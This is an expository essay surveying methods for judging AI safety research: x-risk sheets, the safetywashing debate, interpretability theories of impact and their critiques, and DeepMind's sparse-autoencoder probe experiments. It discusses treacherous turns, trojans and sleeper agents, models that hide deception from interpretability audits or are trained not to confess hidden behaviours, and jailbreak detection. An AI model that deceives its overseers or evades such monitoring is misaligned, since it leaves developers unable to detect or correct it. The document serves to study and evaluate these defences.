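The argument depends most on the third link. A picture of a cat with slightly different pixels is still a picture of a cat, so the trainer knows what the right answer should be. But two plans for running a hospital may differ by one line, and the second may kill the patients, so the trainer can't assume that similar plans have the same right answer. Even according to the sheet, ℓp distances may be irrelevant to objectives, but it contains no replacement. Elsewhere in their appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that future attacks need not be small and could even be perceptible.

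The answer to question 4 describes an AI that games its objective and causes a catastrophe. Adversarial training isn't part of the story, so the reader doesn't learn how events would differ if someone applied it to the AI's objective. The answer would fail the first of the four tests, although it does answer the question on the form.

Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train. The sheet uses this both as evidence under question 9 that the method doesn't advance capabilities and as grounds for ticking box 8, since it gives companies a reason not to use the method. Both answers are fair, but they show that a safety technique can look good on the capabilities questions because of drawbacks that discourage people from adopting it. The sheet also ticks box 6, which suggests that the problem may not persist after human-level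 AI arrives, but it doesn't explain the tick.

### The sheet for Neural Cleanse

Another completed sheet covers *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper by Wang and colleagues on trojans. A trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and sets off with a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes any input towards that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the network probably has a trojan. The recovered pattern may not look like the attacker's trigger, but developers can still use it to train the behaviour away.

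The claimed link to existential risk is that trojans are a small-scale model of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI behaves well until it can safely stop. According to the sheet, this claim could be wrong, and the work irrelevant, if today's trojans are "very different from what real hidden functionality in advanced AI looks like."

Few relevance claims include a sentence like this, and it identifies the right weak point. People plant today's trojans with a particular trigger in mind, whereas an AI waiting for its chance might respond to a whole situation, such as the absence of supervision, that no small patch of pixels can represent. But the sentence only gives a condition under which the work would be irrelevant, not a finding that would show it is. It doesn't specify how different is too different, or what anybody could observe before an advanced AI turns on its developers. The sheet's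 only answer is that there is "at least some chance" that the work will transfer, which is true of a great deal of research.

Researchers could test the condition with a little work. Suppose a team trains several models that misbehave only when they have evidence that nobody is watching, without planting any fixed trigger. A second team, which doesn't know which models these are, uses Neural Cleanse to scan them along with an equal number of normal ones. If the method does no better than guessing, the paper should drop the claim about treacherous turns and keep the one about attackers. A good score would be weaker evidence, because the first team's models might still differ from a model that makes a real treacherous turn.

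The rest of the sheet is also more specific than the one for adversarial training. In its scenario, an attacker uses a trojan to bypass the safety lock on a drug-design service and designs a biological weapon. The scenario still leaves out the scan that would prevent this, but a reader can easily see where it would go, perhaps before the company launches the service. The sheet's reason for leaving Box 6 empty is that unaided humans can't find trojans even in today's networks, so the ability won't come automatically with human-level AI. This reasoning covers what such an AI could find by inspection, but not the detection research it might do with the same tools people use.

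The sheet's answer to question 10 is that reliable trojan detection could lead armies to trust AI more and put it in weapons, but that they would have strong incentives to do so anyway, and that the same tools make it harder for an attacker to take control of a system. Readers may disagree with that judgement, but they can see both the possible harm and the reply. The question doesn't always produce this kind of discussion, and the answer for a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power is "N/A."

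### The argument under "Safetywashing"

The first public dispute about the sheets came within weeks. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for misleadingly presenting a project as good for AI alignment. Scholl's example was a company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl had not spoken to the company but guessed that its project would do more harm than good.

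Hendrycks replied in the comments that this was why he and Mazeika had introduced the sheets. He linked to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which he had posted the day before with a completed sheet. According to that sheet, the work directly counters manipulative AI and "eroded epistemics" (a decline in people's ability to reason well together), and it also lowers the risk of a conflict that would speed up the development of AI weapons.

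A commenter with the username Bird Concept criticized the sheets, comparing them to the safety forms in undergraduate psychology courses, where most students did what they had already planned and bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. Bird Concept quoted a line in the forecasting paper about hoping to help political leaders settle matters of fact in a turbulent world. The commenter argued that at that level of abstraction, you can find a corner case in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, whether or not it really does. Bird Concept also said that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform where top forecasters worked on questions about AI, and had left because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

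TW123, who worked for Hendrycks but wrote without his review, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but argued that they would exploit conversations, blog posts and vagueness much more, since these let them adjust the story to the audience. Without the sheet, funders would still have heard that the forecasting paper was relevant to safety, but Bird Concept would have had no text to criticise. A standard form also stops authors from mentioning only the points that suit them. Those whose work is mostly about capabilities must admit it or construct a "contorted and falsifiable argument" that it isn't.

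Bird Concept is right about what the form allows. The inventor of the keyboard that speeds up a shutdown command could answer question 4 by describing a rogue AI that an engineer stops just in time. The keyboard doesn't advance AI capabilities or reduce performance, so it would get perhaps one tick, for relying on a human, while adversarial training got two. The boxes can be used to identify risky or impractical research, but harmless and irrelevant work gets almost no ticks.

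Bird Concept also predicted that the sheets would *increase* empty claims, but had little evidence for this beyond student experience and a single example. One could test part of the criticism by writing sheets for fifty randomly chosen machine learning papers and asking experienced readers to tell them apart from sincere ones, though neither commenter proposed this. If the readers couldn't, the answers would carry almost no information about relevance.

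TW123's argument shows that a written claim is easier to attack than a spoken one, and Bird Concept's attack on a written passage in the thread is a small example. But the attack didn't get far. TW123 complained that Bird Concept hadn't explained why the forecasting claim was unconvincing, which is hard to do when the claim doesn't lay out any steps. The claim that forecasts could help leaders make better decisions isn't contorted, but it isn't falsifiable either. A critic needs to know which leaders would use the forecasts, what they use now, and how accurate a model must be before they would change their minds.

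A written claim is also useful only if somebody reads it critically. TW123 hoped that funders and reviewers would challenge the answers, and wanted to require sheets only when researchers present a paper as AI safety work or seek AI safety funding for it. This restriction is sensible because it would remove most of the pressure on people who had no wish to discuss safety, although researchers who want the funding would still have a reason to exaggerate.

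Commenters in the thread also discussed indirect effects. MathiasKB, who had left a well-paid job to work on AI as a policy trainee in the European Parliament, admitted that the case for how this work would help had been "strenuous at best". Colleagues justified their own work as field-building or as a way to gain influence. MathiasKB thought people should be very sceptical of work whose direct effects aren't promising. TW123 replied that indirect effects are often very large, citing a billionaire who was funding AI safety research after founding a cryptocurrency exchange. This was evidently Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The example still shows that indirect effects can be large, but hardly anyone in the thread would have guessed that this one would turn out badly.

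### What authors wrote when nobody made them

At least seven papers between June 2022 and March 2024 included a completed sheet, and Hendrycks was an author of three of them. The answers vary widely in quality.

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) could have been a second example in Bird Concept. Its answer to question 2, on direct effects, is that the work addresses existential risk by clarifying the preconditions for any real solution. This answer names no hazard, and an author could say the same of any conceptual paper.

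Other sheets support TW123's point that the form brings out admissions. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from specialised human feedback, concedes that better reward models, which predict which outputs people will prefer, may advance capabilities and hasten existential risk. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a model on people's judgements. Its sheet acknowledges that RLHF's difficulty may have kept it mostly in large labs, so a method that is easier to implement brings its own risk. For question 9, it gives measurements, which readers can check more readily than a statement of intent: a significant improvement on safety benchmarks and no significant change in capabilities.

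*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports under question 9 that its authors deliberately removed all ideas about capabilities from the paper. If the questionnaire prompted this, it changed what they published, but they may have decided before they saw it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) argues that its method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so doesn't make it broadly more capable. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) similarly defends unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model, by saying that it takes capabilities away. These are reasonable answers about side effects, but they leave open whether the nudge or the removal would prevent a catastrophe.

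So the questions about capabilities seem to have worked better than the request for a catastrophe. They are narrower, and experiments can answer some of them. Hendrycks and several colleagues later developed this part of the idea in *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper that shares its title with Scholl's post. They recommend reporting how closely every new safety evaluation correlates with general capabilities. If models that score well on ordinary tests nearly always score well on the safety test too, the safety property will probably improve as models do, and a higher score is poor evidence of a separate safety advance. They also complain that people often decide whether an area is relevant to safety on sociological rather than scientific grounds.

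A correlation is much harder to manipulate than an essay answer, but it only shows whether a benchmark measures something other than general ability. The keyboard's typing speed, for example, would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation also doesn't make a problem unimportant, since a dangerous flaw may persist until much more capable models arrive.

Completed x-risk sheets seem to have become rare after early 2024. Those that exist come from volunteers, many of whom already cared about existential risk, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if a conference made everybody fill one in.

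### When every author has to answer

Machine learning conferences have tried something similar by asking authors to discuss the broader effects of their research on society. Authors rarely did so without a requirement. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Only 15% justified how the project connected to a societal need, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. The papers were influential anyway, so their authors evidently didn't need a social justification to succeed.

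In 2020, NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in every paper. A year later it replaced the requirement with a checklist on which authors indicate whether they have discussed possible negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the 2020 papers. One lesson they drew was that a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance on what a statement should contain. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of 300 and found that authors varied in how specific they were about consequences and how certain they sounded. A test of relevance would ideally lead some researchers to choose a different project, but neither study could show whether writing a statement had that effect.

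A compulsory statement can therefore get authors to write about consequences without working out a mechanism. ICML partly conceded this in its 2025 instructions, which require an impact statement but supply two sentences for authors who have nothing particular to report. They can state that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that its many potential consequences need no special mention. This spares them from inventing a benefit, which was Bird Concept's main worry, but it also lets them meet the requirement without thinking about it.

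Neither conference asks for a catastrophe, and a false story about existential risk may be easier to write than one about hospital waiting times, because nobody can yet compare it with events. The x-risk sheet would be more demanding if question 4 also asked at which point in the scenario somebody uses the research, and what happens if they don't have it. The adversarial training sheet currently has no answer to that, and Neural Cleanse has most of one. Somebody would still have to read the answers and be free to reject them, which is possible in a programme that scores research plans but not when the answers are just published in an appendix.

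## Twenty reasons for interpretability research and the case against them

The x-risk sheet is meant to describe one scenario in which a paper's results prevent harm. Interpretability researchers had many reasons for their work, but most were only a sentence or two long. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda collected the ones he had heard while working at the AI company Anthropic. He spent one to three hours on the post and called its contents scattered and early-stage. The introduction mentions 19 entries, but the list now has 20.

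Some come much closer to a mechanism than others. The grouping below is not Nanda's.

| What happens if the research succeeds | Entries |
|---|---|
| Somebody checks or corrects a particular model | 3: auditing a finished model; 4: auditing it for deception; 7: training it to do the right things for the right reasons; 8: checking alignment at each step when AI systems help to oversee others; 9: putting the tools into the training objective; 18: noticing misalignment during training; 19: stopping a bad training run early; 20: favouring models whose behaviour has a short explanation |
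| Other people decide differently | 5: rivals trust each other's systems; 6: evidence for or against threat models; 10: norms about checking models before release; 11: regulation |
| Researchers know more | 1: faster alignment research; 2: better prediction of future systems; 12 and 13: a field that expects to understand its models; 17: forecasts of sudden jumps in ability |
| People use AI in another way | 15: learning from a model's internals instead of deploying it as an agent; 16: having trusted AI systems interpret stronger ones |
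| Nanda leaves this open | 14: "do we even need a theory of impact?" |

In entry 19, a developer looks inside a model early in training, stops the run if the model seems misaligned, and tries another method before spending more money. Nanda doesn't explain what the developer would see, but the entry identifies a decision and who makes it, so a critic can ask about that missing detail. In entry 12, Nanda says that a field that understands its models better may also understand their failures better. That is a general benefit, and the entry doesn't identify a specific failure.

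A small discussion group gave the reasons off-the-cuff ratings out of ten. Faster alignment research came first, auditing for deception second, prediction of future systems seventh and trust between rivals last. The top-rated reason depends entirely on other people's mechanisms, because speeding up alignment research lowers the risk only if that research itself lowers it.

The entries also overlap. Six of them (3, 4, 8, 9, 18 and 19) need a tool that can detect misalignment from a model's internals. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. But if they all depend on the same tool, and it has a 10% chance of ever existing, the chance that any of them works is at most 10%. Twenty reasons can therefore amount to very few separate ones. None of the twenty traces a failure from beginning to end, either. Nanda later defended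 having many reasons in mind over backchaining from "a specific and fragile theory of change". That defence is good when the routes fail separately, so it is weak for routes that share their hardest step.

### Three questions about the finished research

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who posts under his first name, taught interpretability and had steered many students towards it. After he gave a talk on AI risks and then presented interpretability work, somebody asked him what the point of that work was. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) goes through Nanda's list entry by entry. He deliberately overstated some claims to start a debate. Most of his objections come down to three questions.

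*What would the finished research look like in use?* He calls the answer an "end story". One candidate is enumerative safety, in which researchers list every feature of a model (a pattern in its activity that stands for a concept) and check the list for dangerous ones. If one feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous or may just be able to recognise a gun, and the developer can't tell which from the list. Other dangerous properties consist of harmless pieces. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably includes knowing the date, its location and what its users need, and removing that knowledge would make the product worse.

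Another candidate is to reverse-engineer the whole network. In one study, researchers traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, chooses "Mary" over "John" to complete a sentence. Their diagram is already hard to follow, and it doesn't explain why the model was considering those two names. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, debated this with Charbel-Raphaël in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023). Bushnaq agreed that interpretability was then of basically no practical use, but thought researchers were looking at the wrong units, like someone trying to understand a laptop by asking which transistor belongs to the web browser. He expects a much simpler description to exist at another level, one that would let a person write a language model by hand. Developers could then know before training that a given kind of model could not evade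 their deception detector. This is a proper end story, but it depends on a science that doesn't exist yet.

One test is whether a simpler method would do the same job, and Charbel-Raphaël suspected that one nearly always would. For eight of the twenty reasons, he objects that a more direct method exists. For example, regulators can already require tests of dangerous capabilities without waiting for anyone to understand a model's internals.

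Potts (2025), who works in interpretability and likes the field, gives a later example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals did not help anyone detect or fix the problem. Potts still could not cite a case where interpretability had improved safety, but he would invest in it for the long term because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

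A fair comparison between an interpretability tool and a simpler method measures what the tool adds to that method. Comparing the two only one against one can be too harsh. Suppose that a monitor reading an agent's text catches 90 of 100 deceptive acts, and a probe catches 40, including five that the monitor misses. Using both cuts the number of missed acts from ten to five. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues for interpretability on these grounds, as one imperfect layer among several. He gives up his earlier view that it offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

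One test is whether the harm could still happen if the research succeeded completely. People understand exactly how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël also points to a list of AI risks from the Center for AI Safety and says that at least half don't directly involve deception, though he admits that nobody had claimed otherwise. This is a weak objection to a whole research agenda, since work that addresses only some risks can still be worth doing.

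It works better against a single claim, such as the one about auditing. Charbel-Raphaël quotes Rohin Shah's argument about a perfect audit. If the model is safe, the company would have been fine without the audit. If the model is deadly, the company shelves it, and a less careful competitor destroys the world with a similar one. The claim about auditing therefore needs another step, such as competitors believing the result or using the same tool. Shah later thought he had undersold audits, since rivals may feel less pressure to race against a company they know checks its models thoroughly.

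Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, made a different complaint, that several of the critique's objections, such as the danger of helping capabilities research, apply to any technique for building aligned models. He thought the title should have been about alignment in general. An objection that rules out every technical agenda can't help anyone choose between them. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, its author accepted much of Shah's complaint. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance, and had picked interpretability as a narrow target on which to practise his writing.

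### Auditing for deception

Entry 4 claims that researchers may be able to detect deception without fully understanding a model. Nanda thought this might take "just the ability to look at random bits of the model" and identify what they do. He reasoned that training gives a model feedback on its outputs but none on how it represents its thoughts. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to hide a deceptive thought from them. Others in his discussion group could imagine ways to do it. For example, a person who expects a mind-reader might learn to act on habit and avoid thinking about the deception while deceiving.

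Charbel-Raphaël answered that studying a random piece of a model, such as the circuit for "Mary" and "John", would reveal nothing about deception. He cited alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer any means of fighting deception. He put the field at level 2. He also predicted that if DeepMind ever announced finding deception in a language model, it would probably have found it through ordinary prompting.

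His most serious objection, which also comes from Hubinger, is that there may be nothing to find at the time of the audit. A model may behave well simply because it reasons that obeying a clear overseer is a good way to gain influence. It need not have a plan for when the overseer is gone, just as a cleaning robot in a factory need not have a plan for the jungle. An auditor could therefore read every thought in such a model correctly and still approve it.

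Replying in the comments, Ryan Greenblatt distinguished between two kinds of interpretability. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which builds up from neurons and circuits, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would have to be able to explain 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model, measured in bits. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the full explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations covered hand-picked parts, and a model rebuilt from them typically performed worse than a far smaller one. Greenblatt saw a clearer case for top-down methods, such as deception probes, which look for one high-level property and skip the rest. His reply mostly concedes the objection for circuits and rejects it for probes, but claims that "interpretability" will catch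 deception ignore this distinction.

Shah's comment suggests a way around the problem that there is nothing to find. After a *warning shot*, an incident in which an AI does something alarming but not disastrous, researchers could examine the model to learn whether it was deceiving people, exploiting a badly specified goal or missing a fact. The behaviour would already have happened, so they would know which moment to study. This version of the argument also passes the test of naming a decision, because the developer would repair each of the three faults differently. It requires an incident that people survive and notice.

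Charbel-Raphaël's post used Hubinger's warnings, but Hubinger objected that it left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. One alternative Charbel-Raphaël hoped would work was reading a model's written reasoning. Hubinger doubted this, because a model need not write its deception down in any legible form.

### Predicting future systems

Entry 2 is the hope of finding something like scientific laws of how neural networks change as they grow, so that people can extrapolate from today's systems to later ones. Nanda's example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. These heads form during a short phase of training in which the model rapidly gets better at such copying. Researchers learned from this that models may acquire abilities suddenly.

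Charbel-Raphaël replied that they could have learned it without looking inside the model. They had measured its errors throughout training, and they could test copying by giving it random sequences to repeat. Interpretability contributed the finding that the jump coincided with the appearance of induction heads. He saw the same order of events with "grokking", in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. People noticed the phenomenon before they explained the internals. He asked for counterexamples, and suggested reading conference papers to learn what future systems will look like.

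No commenter cited a correct forecast made using interpretability. Shah said that studying circuits by hand teaches general facts about language models, such as that several algorithms of different strengths often do the same job. He expected these facts to help later interpretability work, but was becoming less excited about projects that produce them. He also defended the research more broadly, arguing that nobody can predict which new tools years of further work will produce, so he doesn't reason backwards very strictly from their uses. Richard Ngo went further and rejected this way of judging new science altogether.

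Another commenter under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* came closer to defending the entry as written. A network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello turned out to contain a model of the board. This suggests that language models may be more capable than they look, which could change someone's forecast. The post had already mentioned this result and suggested that the network's skill at Othello might be evidence enough.

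Nanda also doesn't say in this entry who would use the predictions. It would be easy to design a fair test. Before a company trains its next model, one team would study the internals of the current one and write down which abilities will appear and at what model size. A second team would make the same forecasts from performance curves alone. If the first team did no better over several generations of models, entry 2 would be wrong, at least for the methods that team used.

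### Charbel-Raphaël grades his own post

Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël went back through his post and marked each claim with the probability that he had been right. He was still happy to have written it, but he thought some of its claims were now incorrect.

| Claim from 2023 | His probability | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | Over 90% | It still hadn't reliably predicted any |
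| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% | The "Mary" and "John" circuit was still roughly the best in any language model |
| Many dangers would remain if interpretability succeeded | Over 90% | He was still happy with his list of other risks |
| It is usually better to do the job without interpretability | 30–70% | Basically right so far, but perhaps not in future |
| Auditing deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% | A little too strong |
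| Listing all of a model's features is a doomed strategy | 30–70% | Progress had surprised him |
| Once interpretability is useful, it will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | It probably wouldn't boost capabilities that much |

Much of the change came from *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into a few active components that researchers hope are meaningful. Friends of his had tried the general idea without success, and he was surprised when it worked. He still had doubts, because one such network captured only 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and a model rebuilt from that would be very poor. Google DeepMind's tests on practical tasks soon gave him more reason for caution.

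Probes changed his thinking as well. Anthropic had used simple ones to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. He also withdrew a remark about steering, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. In 2023 he had doubted that steering offered much beyond prompting or further training, but he now thought it might give people better control.

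Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports his confidence about prediction, though somewhat indirectly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier problem than forecasting the next generation of models. A second AI is given a conversation with a first model and asked how likely a particular edit is to change that model's behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function called randomNum(max, min) does in 26 of its 30 attempts, but made the mistake only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Some versions of the predictor could also use one of three tools that read the first model's internal activity.

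None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and a night of automated searching for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The tools' output nearly always included both the edited detail and the behaviour. But the output of one tool, which describes internal activity in words, identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Tools that can't help predict the same model after one small edit are unlikely to help predict its successor. Still, entry 2 is about general laws, which researchers might find without being able to explain a particular answer.

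Steering has done better than Charbel-Raphaël expected in 2023. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now recommends "method minimalism", or trying the simplest method first. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring. Some of the people Charbel-Raphaël had criticised now ask as a working rule whether a simpler method would do, and some of the simple methods they settled on are forms of interpretability.

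Dmitry Vaintrob points out in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* that one plausible story is enough to refute a claim that no mechanism exists, and he offers a few. In one, deception is a high-level behaviour, and only a handful of such behaviours are active as a model writes each word. Checking them could then take little work even if nobody understands the neurons. Vaintrob doesn't consider any of his stories more than 50% likely. His logic is sound, though it sets the same low standard by which the faster keyboard counted as safety research. It refutes the claim that interpretability can't help, but it doesn't show that interpretability deserves more money than something else.

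Charbel-Raphaël's correction on deception is more useful than his original claim. He replaced "out of reach" with the statement that auditing deception *without* interpretability is currently much simpler, which compares two things people can measure. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since measured something close to this in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses.

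Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools, which had another AI write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that work on the models' internals helped with some targets. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Average success hardly changed on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

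The corrected claim holds up well here, and "out of reach" looks too strong, at least for secrets that researchers planted. But some of these behaviours, including flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, which favours prompting. Prompting would reveal much less about a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and if Hubinger is right about the cleaning robot, a probe might detect nothing.

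## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Sparse autoencoders made Charbel-Raphaël more hopeful about interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put far more work into them than he had, over much of 2024. In 2025 the team checked whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about. They mostly didn't, and the team moved on to other work. Its resulting rules for choosing research are a working version of the test that requires an irrelevance finding.

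### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding of these activations, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

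A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, called latents, most of which are zero for any given word. Each latent has a fixed pattern of activations, d₁, d₂ and so on. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the patterns of the active latents:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

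Here x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves on a great deal of text to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that are not zero).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for using fewer latents. (Some versions penalise the total size of the latents instead of their number.) Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations unchanged, which would be perfectly accurate but explain nothing. The penalty favours giving each common pattern its own latent. Ideally, a request in French for a cake recipe activates one latent for French, one for requests and one for baking, although nobody specified these patterns in advance.

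Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check the latents against one. They mostly compared designs by how much reconstruction error remained at a given level of sparsity. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team improved this measure but learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would make activations interpretable. Although zero error would have been a triumph, nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error would make possible.

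An autoencoder that scores higher on this measure could still be less useful for safety monitoring. Suppose a user's harmful intent accounts for a thousandth of the variation in a model's activations. An autoencoder that captures 99.9% of the variation could lose all the information about that intent, while one that captures 95% could keep it.

Interpretability scores for latents have a similar problem. The usual score measures how well a written description predicts when each latent is active, averaged over all latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported DeepMind's 2025 results, describe an autoencoder that would score very well because nearly all of its latents each detect one specific pair of words. A comparatively small number of incomprehensible latents would do all the reconstruction.

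### A test on harmful requests

The team reasoned that if autoencoders could ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a task that it could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and that could be described without mentioning interpretability. It chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying.

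The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which gives a weight to every number in the activations. Such a probe can learn accidental clues. For example, it may learn to detect brackets if every harmful example in its training data ends with one. A probe that can use only a few latents should be less prone to this if the latents represent concepts such as danger or violence. The team therefore predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to new kinds of data.

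The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. It added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, including one that has the model play a "cocky genius". It also made some harmless examples from harmful text by changing the task, for instance to counting the words. The new data came from other collections and had two other jailbreaks and two other harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. Where jailbreaks came in a range of strengths, the team used the weaker ones in training to make the final test harder. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the new data.

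| What the probe could use | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations (the ordinary probe) | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse, though the best latent came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the ordinary probe |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the ordinary probe | 0.039 to 0.048 below it |

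The ordinary probe generalised almost perfectly, while the supposedly more robust probes lost accuracy on the data where the team had expected them to do well. The last row shows that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. The drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about 1 time in 20, up from about 1 in 1,000.

The team also tested whether its choice of training data explained the poor results. It had trained its public autoencoders without any of the model's own chat replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter in conversation. Training new autoencoders on chat data and further training the old ones helped by about the same amount, but closed only about half of the gap.

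The autoencoders did help the team prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this clue and several others before comparing the probes. Removing them made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same clues and generalised worse. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such clues with simpler methods, such as reading the texts to which an ordinary probe gives its highest scores (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

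### Why one failure was not enough

The team found the result disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. Other groups were getting similar results on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets and found that autoencoder probes rarely did best, except perhaps where labels were very unreliable or examples scarce. Apollo Research found that ordinary probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour, the imaginary team's goal for its probe. Farrell and colleagues got poor results when they attempted unlearning by suppressing latents, as did Wu and colleagues on steering.

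Some evidence favored sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that using latents to train a classifier for bioweapons requests had advantages in a few scenarios, though they called raw activations a strong baseline. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also reports that this method beat ordinary probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that it doesn't consistently beat a more flexible probe that also reads the whole prompt.

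The team waited for several results because a single failure is weak evidence that a tool is useless. Suppose a useful tool would beat simpler methods on 30% of reasonable tasks, and a useless one on 2%. These figures are invented but roughly plausible for a general-purpose tool. A success then multiplies the odds that the tool is useful by 0.30/0.02 = 15, and a failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. Someone who initially gave the tool a 50% chance of being useful would lower that to about 42% after one failure and about 16% after five.

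That calculation wrongly assumes the five failures were independent. The groups used similar autoencoders, and if those were badly made, one fault could explain several results, so the update should be smaller. But the team had other reasons for doubt. Some concepts were missing from the autoencoders, and some latents failed to respond when they should have. The few clear successes tended to involve contrived settings or very simple concepts. The team argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they beat other methods.

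The team gave research on improving autoencoders lower priority in favor of other work, including work on models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It suggested that the field as a whole had over-invested in autoencoders. It still recommended them for exploring a model when you don't know what you're looking for. For example, they had helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model and discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. For detecting something you can already specify, the team thought it was better to collect examples and train a probe.

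### The rules the team drew

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, says it would have struggled to reach this decision with any confidence by watching reconstruction error. It recommends a different way to run a project:

1. *Choose a North Star.* This is a meaningful intermediate goal on the way to advanced AI going well, such as being able to detect deception in future systems.
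2. *Choose a proxy task.* It should be objective. For deception, one option is to catch today's models lying about having faked their test results.
3. *Ask whether success would change your mind.* If you succeeded at the task, would you believe that you had made progress towards the North Star? If not, find another task.
4. *Try simple methods first.* These include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. Develop something new only when they fail.
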